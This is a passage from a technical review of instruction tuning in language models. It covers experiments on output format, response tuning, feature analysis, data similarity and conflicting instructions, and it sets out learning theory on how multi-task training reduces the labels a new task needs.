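The wrong-answer data also had fewer forms, so the gap between 68.1% and 98.5% doesn't isolate the effect of correct answers. But the gain from 1.2% to 68.1% shows that training on wrong answers can teach a model how to retrieve correct ones. This is a more controlled version of the finding that wrong examples did little harm to T5.

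Jang and colleagues traced the effect to the model's internal state just before it answers. When they replaced that state in a failing list prompt with the state from a successful statement, accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. But transfer between forms was limited. The five-form copy was right only 16.5% of the time on "X's capital is", which shared little wording with the practice forms.

This experiment suggests how general instructions could help a specialist model trained on raw text. A model might learn facts from clinical notes and still fail to give them in answer to a doctor's question, unless it has also been trained to answer questions. Real notes state facts in many more ways than the made-up data did, so the effect is likely to be smaller in practice.

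Output format can also mislead researchers about how much a model has learned. In *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning*, Gan, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked an untuned model for the same answers in four formats, including plain text and a JSON field. The format changed its accuracy by an average of 22.5 points across six tasks, and by 70 points on one set of science questions.

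They also fine-tuned models on a task in one format and tested them in the others. If $\Delta(j \to k)$ is the gain in format $k$ after training in format $j$, their lock index for a task is

$$\text{Lock}(j) = 1 - \frac{\text{mean}_{k \neq j}\,\Delta(j \to k)}{\Delta(j \to j)}$$

with a small constant in place of the denominator if the model gained nothing. A model that gained 40 points in its training format and an average of 4 in the others would have an index of 0.9. Gan and colleagues found cases in which training raised accuracy by more than 40 points in one format and almost nothing in the rest. Instruction tuning on varied prompts may reduce this problem, which they studied in models trained on one format at a time.

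Instruct models still have trouble with unfamiliar formats. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) reports that at least ten of them scored below chance when multiple-choice options were labelled with Roman numerals, and it attributes this to formatting habits from instruction tuning.

Other evidence suggests that models learn more than the output format. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists, compared three instruct models with their base versions. Given solved examples, the base versions already followed the list format moderately well. The instruct versions were only slightly better at formatting, but their answers were much more accurate. Instruct models usually go through several kinds of training, so the source of that accuracy is unclear, but better formatting can't explain it.

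### Abilities the base model already has

If tuning mainly exposes existing abilities, a model should learn to follow instructions from data that contain no instructions. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* on two 7-billion-parameter base models, Llama 2 and OLMo. OLMo is the better test because its developers hadn't deliberately included instruction data in its pretraining.

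The first method, response tuning, used the 1,030 answers in LIMA without their instructions. Ordinary instruction tuning raises the probability of an answer $y$ given an instruction $x$, or $P(y \mid x)$. Response tuning leaves the instruction blank and raises only $P(y)$, so the model learns what good answers look like but is never shown which answer belongs to which instruction.

The researchers also fine-tuned models on a single narrow task each, such as writing a poem for a given title. A judge model then compared each model's answers to general requests with those of a model tuned on LIMA's questions and answers. A 50% win rate would mean the two models were equally good.

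| Training | Llama 2 win rate | OLMo win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA answers without questions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School mathematics | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poetry | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model trained only on poems still wrote an ordinary explanation when asked how US states got their names. A model trained on chess games, however, answered almost everything with a list of moves. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this was partly because nearly all chess games begin in one of a few ways, which makes the opening moves easy to learn as a fixed response.

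The team tested whether the base models could already match answers to questions by comparing the probability of the right answer with that of an answer to a different question. Llama 2 gave the right answer a higher probability 80.4% of the time before tuning and 77.4% after, and OLMo did so 74.5% of the time before and 74.3% after. The base models could therefore usually do this, but they gave other kinds of text, such as a continuation of the question, a higher probability than either answer.

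Finally, Hewitt and colleagues changed Llama 2's output with three handwritten rules and no training. At each step, they multiplied the base model's probability for the next token $w$ by a score from the rules, then rescaled the results to add up to 1:

$$P(w \mid x) = \frac{P_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\,P_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

The rules made the model more likely to stop as its answer grew longer, discouraged repetition, and changed the probabilities of 15 tokens. For example, they made "I" less likely because the base model often used it to begin a refusal. This version won 24.4% of comparisons, about as many as the model trained on school mathematics. Removing any one rule lowered the win rate to between 10% and 16%.

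These results agree with earlier work by Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues, who found that a base model would have chosen the same token as its tuned version about 78% of the time. According to *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025), most of the differences they found were in stylistic words, such as those that link sentences, while the factual content came from the base model.

### Why good chat answers don't imply accurate labels

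*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) independently tested response tuning on four newer models and three sets of answers. Human judges found most of the models' answers acceptable. Response-tuned Gemma 2 models with 9 billion parameters won an average of 40% of comparisons against versions trained on instruction-answer pairs.

Unlike Hewitt and colleagues, this team also used benchmarks with known answers. The table gives average scores on six of them, covering knowledge, common sense, science and mathematics. The tuned models were trained on Alpaca's data.

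| Model | Untuned | Instructions and answers | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.9 | 56.2 | 54.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 64.9 | 60.5 | 61.1 |

The untuned models rarely gave a usable answer to a chat request. Tuning made them much better at chatting but somewhat less accurate on the benchmarks, where the untuned models scored highest.

A chat judge prefers answers that are relevant, clear and complete. A base model that rambles loses almost every comparison, so any change that makes it answer and stop greatly improves its results. Labelled tasks, by contrast, are scored on whether the model chooses the right category, however fluent its explanation. The categories may also depend on conventions that conversational skill doesn't teach, like those for discharge summaries in the clinical tests.

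A hospital therefore can't infer much from a 43% win rate in chat about how well a model will sort its notes. But the results on existing abilities suggest that a small amount of general tuning is unlikely to teach the model the distinction if the base model can't make it at all.

Pairing answers with instructions still helped somewhat. An and colleagues broke complicated requests into separate requirements, such as putting keywords in brackets after each question. Llama met 77% of the requirements after training on complete pairs and 69% after training on answers alone. Gemma met 79% and 74%, respectively. This is some of the best evidence here that a model learns to use instructions during tuning, although the effect is much smaller than the overall improvement in chat.

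### What changes inside the model

Researchers can also look for new abilities in a model's internal activity. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained two copies of each base model on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions from a stronger model, and the other by reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correct final answer.

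They compared the copies using a sparse crosscoder, a network that describes the activations of several models in terms of one shared list of features. A feature is a pattern of activity that may correspond to a particular concept or function. For each feature, the crosscoder has one set of weights for reconstructing the base model's activations and another for the tuned model's. If $w_{\text{base}}$ and $w_{\text{tuned}}$ are the sizes of these two sets, the feature's score is

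$$\frac{w_{\text{tuned}}}{w_{\text{base}} + w_{\text{tuned}}}$$

A score near 0.5 means the base and tuned models share the feature, and a score near 1 means it belongs almost entirely to the tuned model. In both cases, the models shared most features. But supervised fine-tuning produced many more features specific to the tuned model, and most of the strongest appeared early in training. Reinforcement learning kept more of the base model's features and changed them gradually.

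The supervised copies also lost more of their other abilities. Qwen2.5 7B scored 77.6% on a test of common sense before training, 30.1% after supervised fine-tuning and 76.1% after reinforcement learning. This suggests that narrow supervised training can damage other abilities, but it doesn't test FLAN's method, which used short answers to many kinds of task. The supervised copies trained with a learning rate 50 times as high, so larger updates may account for part of the difference.

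Shi and colleagues then looked for features that were more active when the reinforcement-trained model answered correctly and the base model didn't. They found 50 such features in one model and 16 in the other. Amplifying them in the base models corrected the answers to between 12.5% and 55.6% of the missed questions, depending on the model and test. The team concludes that the base models already contained the necessary knowledge but didn't use it.

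That conclusion is plausible, but these figures are weaker evidence than they appear. The questions were multiple-choice and the base model had got them all wrong, so any disturbance that changed its answers would make some of them right. One of the additional tests had only two options per question, so every changed answer was correct.

### Similarity between training and test data

A model may do well on a held-out task because it trained on very similar examples. He, Ding and colleagues (2024) studied this in *The Right Time Matters* by changing the order of the training data. They tuned Llama 2 7B on Flan-mini, a smaller collection drawn partly from Flan's data, with 1,600 tasks for training and 225 for testing.

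On Super-Natural Instructions, scores on held-out tasks rose from about 15 to more than 35 after 160 training examples. That is too few to teach hundreds of tasks, so this early gain more likely came from learning the format or exposing abilities the model already had.

To test the effect of training order, He and colleagues turned each example into a vector and measured its similarity to the test examples. They trained the model with the most similar examples first, the least similar first, or in random order. The loss on held-out tasks fell fastest when the most similar examples came first and slowest when they came last.

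Similarity between individual examples mattered more than their task labels. Ordering whole tasks by their average similarity reduced the loss more slowly than ordering examples individually. Two examples from different datasets may have more in common than two from the same dataset, so the number of tasks in a collection can be a poor guide to how useful the collection is for a given target.

In an additional experiment, similar data helped even when introduced partway through training. One model trained only on dissimilar examples. Another switched from dissimilar to similar examples about halfway through, and its loss then fell further than the first model's.

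He and colleagues measured success by the loss, which also falls when a model learns the usual length and wording of the answers. Similar examples often share a format, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of similarity and format. They also used only one base model and a few runs. Similarity may help only a little in practice. When Ivison and colleagues searched for training examples similar to the target task in an earlier experiment, their model did only slightly better than with random subsets balanced across tasks.

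### When instruction tuning makes fine-tuning worse

Under the similarity explanation, training on other tasks could hurt performance on a new one. Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Multi-Task Transfer Matters During Instruction-Tuning*, observed this. They tuned a 770-million-parameter T5 on 619 tasks from Super-Natural Instructions, then fine-tuned small adapters on up to 40 examples from each of 93 held-out tasks.

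The ordinary T5 learned these tasks faster and reached higher scores than the instruction-tuned T5, even when the tuned model's prompts included three solved examples, as they had during instruction tuning. However, instruction tuning greatly improved the model's ability to learn from examples in the prompt.

This conflicts with the earlier comparison of T0 and its base model, in which multi-task training added 8.7 points after fine-tuning on 20 to 70 labels. The T0 comparison used a larger model, with 3 billion parameters, and different tasks. The training setup may matter too. Mueller and colleagues trained for about 300,000 steps on batches of only 16 examples. Kung and Peng got much better results with batches of at least 128, using the same collection and a T5 of the same size.

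Other results from Mueller and colleagues also suggest that the harm isn't inevitable:

- Using ten examples per training task instead of up to 5,000 improved both fine-tuning and learning from examples in the prompt.
- Adding one step of training on raw text for every three steps of instruction tuning reduced the harm to fine-tuning and also improved learning from examples in the prompt.
- Most of the damage happened in the first 50,000 steps. After that, both abilities improved together.

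The team thinks that learning from examples in the prompt depends on the same general knowledge as fine-tuning. Across the held-out tasks, the losses from the two methods had a correlation of 0.936, but some tasks are harder than others, which would produce a high correlation even if the methods had nothing else in common. A better test compared models tuned on 50 and 5,000 examples per task. Tasks that became harder to learn by fine-tuning usually also became harder to learn from the prompt, with a correlation of 0.705.

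### Instructions that conflict with the task

Most tests of instruction following use tasks that a model can guess from the input alone. If the input is a film review followed by "positive or negative", for example, a model can guess the task without the instruction. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (Farajidizaji and Raina, 2026) avoided this by telling models to choose a wrong option, give the opposite sentiment or double the answer to a mathematics problem.

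They measured how often a model ignored the unusual instruction on questions that it could answer correctly when asked normally. If $y$ is the correct answer, $\hat{y}^{\text{s}}$ the answer to the standard instruction and $\hat{y}^{\text{ns}}$ the answer to the unusual one, the failure rate is

$$P(\hat{y}^{\text{ns}} = y \mid \hat{y}^{\text{s}} = y)$$

The table shows results for instruct models in the Qwen3.5 family on one dataset of each type, averaged over three wordings of the instruction.

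| Parameters | Reading: accuracy | Reading: failure rate | Sentiment: accuracy | Sentiment: failure rate | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 70.2% | 95.7% | 88.1% | 95.7% | 8.7% | 60.7% |
| 2B | 81.1% | 98.0% | 89.8% | 89.8% | 5.9% | 21.5% |
| 4B | 90.6% | 80.7% | 90.0% | 29.5% | 48.3% | 19.9% |
| 9B | 92.8% | 25.1% | 89.3% | 20.0% | 78.3% | 5.2% |
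| 27B | 95.0% | 4.2% | 90.2% | 2.7% | 97.0% | 17.7% |

The smallest model classified sentiment almost as accurately as the largest under the normal instruction, but when told to reverse the sentiment, it still gave the true one for 89% of the texts. It had learned to do the task without learning to follow instructions about it. The largest model usually complied, though its failure rate on MultiArith, a mathematics dataset, was higher than the 9-billion-parameter model's. The two smallest models solved too few of MultiArith's 180 problems for their failure rates there to mean much.

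The failure rates of mid-sized models depended heavily on the wording. On sentences from financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model failed 57% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 47 points across the three wordings, so some wordings must have worked almost every time and others hardly at all.

The test is difficult for small models. On reading and sentiment questions, the models had to answer immediately, with their reasoning mode turned off. To choose a wrong option on purpose, a model must identify the right one and then avoid it before producing its first token. Some models may therefore have failed because they couldn't work through both steps before answering. Farajidizaji and Raina didn't try to identify the cause of the failures, and they tested only one family of models.

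This result matters for anyone who wants a small model to sort documents into unusual categories. If a company's definition of "urgent" differs from the ordinary one, a small instruct model may apply the ordinary meaning however carefully the prompt explains the difference. Labelling examples that show the company's definition would be a better use of effort than rewording the prompt further.

### How the explanations fit together

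The explanations based on format, existing abilities and similarity are compatible. A base model may contain the information needed for an answer but be unable to produce it until it learns how to respond, and training on similar tasks can teach both the form of the answer and some of its content. Models can also learn to use instructions, but the evidence for a general ability to do so is much stronger for large models than for small ones.

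No single explanation is sufficient. Learning the output format can't explain why T5 scored nine points above random guessing after training on 200 examples per task. If tuning only exposed existing abilities, every narrow dataset might be expected to work, but a chess dataset did not.

The format explanation predicts the largest gain when there are no labels, at least on classification tasks. T5 gained about 30 points by producing permitted answers. But a few dozen labelled examples also show the model which answers are allowed, so this gain should shrink quickly. The gain should also shrink quickly when tuning only helps a base model select among abilities it already has, as in sentiment analysis, where FLAN's base model needed only five examples to catch up.

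The similarity explanation predicts that the gain is largest when a few dozen labelled examples are available. Those examples can show the format but may be too few to teach a difficult distinction. Thousands of examples from a closely related task can supply some of what is missing. Mathematical accounts of multi-task learning make a related assumption, that the tasks share an internal representation.

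The T0 results fit this prediction because T0's average lead over its base model hardly shrank when both received a few dozen labels. The lead grew on COPA, whose questions about cause and effect resemble those in Cosmos QA, one of T0's training datasets.

None of these experiments varied both the similarity of the training tasks and the number of target labels, so the size of this advantage is uncertain. A developer can partly test the explanations on a new task by restricting the base and instruct models to the permitted answers before comparing them. If the instruct model's lead disappears, it came mostly from answering in the right format, and a few labels may be enough to close the gap. If the lead remains, the instruct model is probably a better starting point for fine-tuning, although the T5 results show that this still needs checking.

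## Mathematical accounts of why many tasks reduce the labels needed

If tasks share structure, a model can learn the shared part from tasks with plenty of labels and use the scarce labels only for what is specific to each remaining task. Theorists usually express this with a shared-representation model, in which every task uses the same features of the input but has its own simple predictor that turns them into an answer.

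Suppose a company wants to answer many questions about its emails, and tone, topic and urgency are enough to answer them all. Learning to detect those features in raw text takes many labels. Once a model has learned them from earlier tasks, a new task needs only enough labels to learn how much weight to give each feature.

### The cost of features and the cost of a predictor

Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, write the rule for task $j$ as

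$$f_j(h(x))$$

The representation $h$ turns an input $x$ into features, and the predictor $f_j$ turns the features into an answer. The learner chooses $h$ from a set $\mathcal{H}$ and each $f_j$ from a set $\mathcal{F}$. $C(\mathcal{H})$ and $C(\mathcal{F})$ measure the complexity of these sets. For a linear model, complexity is roughly the number of adjustable weights.

The learner first fits $h$, along with one predictor per task, on $t$ source tasks with $n$ labelled examples each. It then freezes $h$ and fits a new predictor on $m$ examples of the target task. The source tasks need about $C(\mathcal{H}) + tC(\mathcal{F})$ examples in total, and the target task needs only about $C(\mathcal{F})$. Without the source tasks, the target task would need roughly $C(\mathcal{H}) + C(\mathcal{F})$.

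Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound on the target task's excess error (how much worse the learner does than the best possible rule) is

$$\frac{1}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal{H})+t\,C(\mathcal{F})}{nt}}+\sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal{F})}{m}}$$

The part with $m$ is the error from fitting the new predictor. The rest is the error from imperfect features, which more target labels can't reduce because $h$ is frozen. The number $\nu$ measures how well the source tasks cover the features.

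Earlier bounds, such as one by Andreas Maurer and colleagues in 2016, improved with the number of source tasks but not with the number of examples per task. They required only that the tasks be random draws from a population. A few random tasks can miss a feature that the next task needs, however many examples each task has. Tripuraneni and colleagues get a better bound, in which all $nt$ examples help, by assuming that the source tasks cover the features.

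### A worked example

Du, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, give a precise result for linear models. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, the representation reduces it to $k$ weighted sums, and the predictor is a weighted sum of those. In the notation used above, the excess error is at most a constant times

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{kd\log(rn)}{a\,nt}+\frac{k+\log(1/\delta)}{m}\right)$$

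Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the label noise, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. The number $a$ measures how well the source inputs cover the range of the target inputs, and $r$ measures how unevenly the source inputs vary across directions.

With 1,000 input dimensions, 10 shared features and 100 target labels, the target part of the bound is 10/100, or 0.1 times the noise variance, ignoring $\delta$. For a model trained on the target task alone, the standard rate of $d/m$ gives 1,000/100, or 10.

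The formula applies only when labels outnumber weights, and 100 labels can't determine 1,000 separate weights, so the error of 10 isn't a realistic prediction. Comparing the labels needed to reach the same error is safer. A model that learns the task alone needs about 10,000 labels to reach an error of 0.1, while one that already has the right features needs 100.

The source tasks also have to provide those features. The table assumes 10,000 examples per source task and the most favourable inputs ($a = r = 1$), and leaves out the unknown constant.

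| Source tasks | Source labels in total | Error from features | Error from predictor | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200,000 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 1 million | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 10 million | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

With 20 source tasks, imperfect features cause most of the error. Extra target labels don't improve frozen features, so the rate for learning the task alone would drop below the shared model's bound at about 2,150 target labels. The exact crossing point means little because the constants are unknown, but the crossing shows why an early advantage from other tasks can disappear, as it did in Tk-Instruct's learning curves.

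The theorem also makes several demanding assumptions:

- Each source task has many more than $d$ examples, here well over 1,000. That is enough to learn each source task on its own.
- There are at least $2k$ source tasks, here 20.
- The source inputs vary in every direction in which the target inputs vary. A source collection of film reviews might not meet this condition for clinical notes.
- The source tasks use all $k$ features about evenly.
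- The target task is a random draw that doesn't favour any feature. For one fixed target, the bound can be up to $k$ times larger.

FLAN's mixture included datasets as small as CommitmentBank, with 250 examples, so the requirement for large source tasks is a problem. *Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task* (Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari and colleagues, 2023) shows that if a linear rule on $k$ shared features can solve each yes-or-no task perfectly, $k+2$ examples per source task are enough to learn the features, or 12 examples when $k = 10$. But the number of tasks in the guarantee grows exponentially with $k$. For $k = 10$ and an error of 10%, it is about $10^{21}$, ignoring constant factors, so the result shows what is possible in principle but is not a guide to building a dataset.

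The same paper shows when sharing starts to help with the training tasks themselves. With no more tasks than features, it saves nothing, and each task needs labels in proportion to $d+1$. With more tasks than features, the requirement per task is proportional to about

$$\frac{dk}{t}+k$$

In the example, this falls from 110 at 100 tasks to 20 at 1,000. It cannot fall below $k$, because the model must still learn a separate predictor for each task.

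### Task diversity

The learner can learn only the features that its source tasks use. If none of the company's earlier tasks depends on urgency, the learner could replace its urgency feature with noise and still do equally well on all of them. It would then fail on a new task that depends on urgency, even with millions of source examples.

Tripuraneni and colleagues turn this into a definition. Let $\bar{d}(h')$ be the average increase in loss on the source tasks when the learner uses features $h'$ instead of the true ones and refits the predictors. Let $d_0(h')$ be the increase on whichever possible target task suffers most. The source tasks are $(\nu, \epsilon)$-diverse if, for every $h'$ in $\mathcal{H}$,

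$$d_0(h') \le \frac{\bar{d}(h')}{\nu}+\epsilon$$

Features that work well on diverse source tasks must therefore work reasonably well on every target task the definition covers. When $\nu$ is small, features that perform well on the source tasks can still perform badly on the target.

For linear predictors, $\nu$ depends on how evenly the tasks' weights cover the features. Suppose there are two features, tone and urgency. If one task uses only tone and another only urgency, each with a weight of 1, the measure of coverage is 0.5. If three tasks all have a weight of 1 on tone and weights of 0, 0.1 and −0.1 on urgency, it is about 0.007. The part of the bound due to imperfect features is 75 times as large in the second case. Because that part shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, offsetting the increase would take about 5,600 times as many examples per task. Adding one task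 that relies on urgency would take far fewer.

Nobody can check this condition directly on real tasks, because it concerns the true features and predictors. Bouniot, Redko and colleagues (2020) note in *Improving Few-Shot Learning through Multi-task Representation Learning Theory* that the theorists offered no experimental evidence that meeting it helps. Bouniot's group measured how evenly the learned predictors covered the features in two methods for classifying images from a few examples. Coverage became more even during training in one method and less even in the other. Adding a penalty for uneven coverage improved accuracy on standard image tests.

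### Multi-task fine-tuning of pretrained models

Instruction tuning starts from a model that has already learned features from raw text. In *Towards Few-Shot Adaptation of Foundation Models via Multitask Finetuning*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2024) add this pretraining step to the theory. They compare a pretrained model with the same model after fine-tuning on several source tasks, fitting a simple classifier for the target task on top of each.

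Their definition of diversity is similar to the one above. They also define consistency, $\kappa$, as the largest loss on a target task that can result from using the source tasks' best features instead of the target's own. Adding unrelated source tasks can improve coverage but increase $\kappa$.

Write $B$ for a quantity proportional to the pretraining loss, and $L_s$ for the average loss on the source tasks with the best features for them. The bound on the target task's extra loss is

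$$\frac{B-L_s}{\nu}+\kappa \quad\text{without multi-task fine-tuning,}\qquad \frac{\alpha B-L_s}{\nu}+\kappa \quad\text{with it}$$

Here $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, and is smaller when fine-tuning reaches a lower loss on enough tasks and examples. Both are upper bounds on error, so a smaller bound for the fine-tuned model doesn't prove that its actual error is lower.

Xu and colleagues illustrate diversity with a small linear model, but its numbers are inconsistent. For five source features, their theorem puts $\nu$ at 0.21 or more, while the appendix formula behind it gives 0.02. In the same example, a small change to the best features for the source tasks alters the source loss in proportion to the square of the change, but can alter the target loss in direct proportion. For small enough changes, no positive $\nu$ then satisfies the definition of diversity. The idea that source tasks must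 cover the target's features is still sensible, but this example doesn't establish the guarantee.

The experiments are more useful. In one, the team fine-tuned a pretrained image model on different numbers of tasks, each of which was to sort images into 15 categories. The table gives accuracy on new categories with one labelled image per category.

| Images per source task | 200 tasks | 400 tasks | 800 tasks |
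|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 68.3 | 71.4 | 75.6 |
| 300 | 71.4 | 75.6 | 78.7 |
| 600 | 75.6 | 78.7 | 80.3 |

Doubling the number of tasks helped exactly as much as doubling the images per task, as the theory predicts. But all the tasks drew on the same 351 categories, so adding a new task was much like adding examples to an old one. Language tasks differ much more from one another, and in CrossFit, extra examples per task helped very little.

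Another experiment varied coverage while keeping the number of images fixed. On handwritten characters, accuracy was 74.7% without fine-tuning, 80.3% after fine-tuning on 10 kinds of character and 95.4% after fine-tuning on 964. The consistency term suggests that unrelated data does harm, and adding general photographs to a training set of sketches did lower accuracy on new sketches, by 1.3 to 4.3 points for all three pretrained models.

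The team also tested RoBERTa on 14 language datasets. They fine-tuned it on a few examples from other datasets, then on 16 examples per class from the target dataset. One version used all the other datasets and improved 10 of 15 scores. A second used only a selection of similar datasets and improved 11. On average, the two versions were almost equally good. They report gains on 12 scores by counting the better version for each score.

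The whole gain came from tasks that compare two sentences, such as natural language inference and paraphrase. Their average rose from 69.9 to 73.7, while the average for single-sentence tasks fell slightly. The sentence-pair tasks may share features, but they also used nearly identical prompts and the same answer words, so part of the gain may come from RoBERTa learning the format.

### Pretraining and changing features

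In the basic shared-representation model, all features come from labelled source tasks. A language model learns most of its features from raw text, so instruction tuning adds less. The hundredfold saving in the worked example is therefore far too optimistic for FLAN. A target task can also succeed when the diversity condition fails, because the base model may already have a feature that the source tasks lack.

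The basic theory also assumes that the features stay fixed during training on the target task, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes them. Tripuraneni and colleagues left the case of changing features to later work. Block, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Learning Adaptable Foundation Models*, studied linear models that adapt through a low-rank change to the weights, which acts in only a few directions. They proved that ordinary training on many tasks doesn't generally produce the best starting point for such a change.

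Suppose, for example, that each task's ideal weights are a common set plus a change in one direction, and that the direction differs between tasks. Training one model on all the tasks gives the common weights plus the average of the changes. To learn a new task from there, the model must remove that average and add the new change, and an adjustment in one direction usually can't do both. This may be one reason instruction tuning sometimes makes later fine-tuning worse, as it did for a small T5 in one of the earlier experiments.

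### How many examples an instruction is worth

None of these models includes instructions. In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) treat a task description as information about the answer that the model has before it sees any examples. They measure the description's value as the number of labelled examples that would reduce the error by the same amount.

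In their main model, a task is an unknown list of $d$ weights. A description points to approximately the right weights, and $c$ measures how precise it is. With a noise variance of 1, the error from using the description alone is $d/c$. If the model knows almost nothing about the task in advance, the error after $t$ examples without a description is

$$\frac{d}{t-d-1}$$

The two are equal when $t = c+d+1$, so the description is worth that many examples. With five weights and a precision of 100, that is about 106 examples.

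A description is worth much less if it might belong to a different task. If it is right with probability $p$, its value without examples can't exceed about $p^2d$, however precise it is. When $p = 0.9$, the same description is worth fewer than five examples. Examples let the model check whether the description fits, and after 100 of them the description is worth another 83 examples.

Nguyen and colleagues also trained small transformers on this problem. The more often descriptions had been right in training, the more the networks relied on them when given no examples. Networks trained on descriptions that were right 90% of the time got only 60% of the possible benefit when every test description was right. This suggests that mislabelled instructions in a tuning set could teach a model to rely too little on correct ones, though the study didn't test this on language instructions.

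Current language models used precise descriptions well mainly when they could reason before answering. With reasoning, four of six models came close to the best possible predictions on a simple number-guessing task. Without reasoning, none of the five models tested got as much as a third of the possible benefit from the most precise descriptions. The prompts stated precision as a number, which real instructions almost never do.

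### Recognising and combining known tasks

A model may also need few labels because it recognises the target as a task it already knows. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, analyse a model that chooses among tasks represented in its pretraining. If an ideal version of this model gets $N$ examples and a familiar instruction, its error is at most

$$\beta e^{-\alpha N}$$

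The rate $\alpha$ depends on how well the examples separate the right task from its closest competitor, and $\beta$ includes the effect of the instruction. A real model requires an extra term for how far it departs from the ideal.

Suppose an ambiguous instruction makes the wrong task 81 times as likely as the right one, and each example is three times as likely under the right task. The instruction sets only the initial odds, and each example then multiplies the odds of the right task by three. After four examples the two tasks are equally likely, and after eight the right one is 81 times as likely as the wrong one.

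The analysis is less secure for an instruction that pretraining never paired with the right task. Under ordinary probability rules, such an instruction would rule that task out permanently. Tong and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the model treats the unfamiliar wording as a finite amount of evidence against the task. Examples can then outweigh that evidence, but real models may not behave this way.

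Tasks made from familiar steps can extend a model's range much further. Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, consider tasks with $S$ steps and $D$ possible operations at each step, which gives $D^S$ tasks. Given enough examples of each training task, their theorem needs only

$$D\ln(100\,DS)$$

randomly chosen tasks for a learner to identify a new one from a few examples with at least 98% probability. With ten operations and five steps, about 86 training tasks cover a family of 100,000. This is possible because a modest random sample will almost certainly include every operation at every step.

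The theorem requires training data that show the result of each step. In an experiment with 45 tasks, each combining two hidden digits from a ten-digit string, transformers trained only on final answers did little better than chance on new tasks. When the training data included the intermediate step, they became almost perfect as the number of training tasks grew. Training could still fail if the tasks were badly chosen, even when they included nearly the whole family. Most of FLAN's 2021 datasets gave only final answers, so the theorem offers little direct support for FLAN's results.

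Two other papers study task variety in very small transformers. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) proves that variety can speed up the training of a one-layer model with simplified attention, which is different from reducing the labels a new task needs. *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) found that training on more tasks generally made information about unseen mathematical properties easier to extract from a model's internal state. Whether that helped the model perform a new task depended on which tasks it had learned together and on the fine-tuning learning rate.
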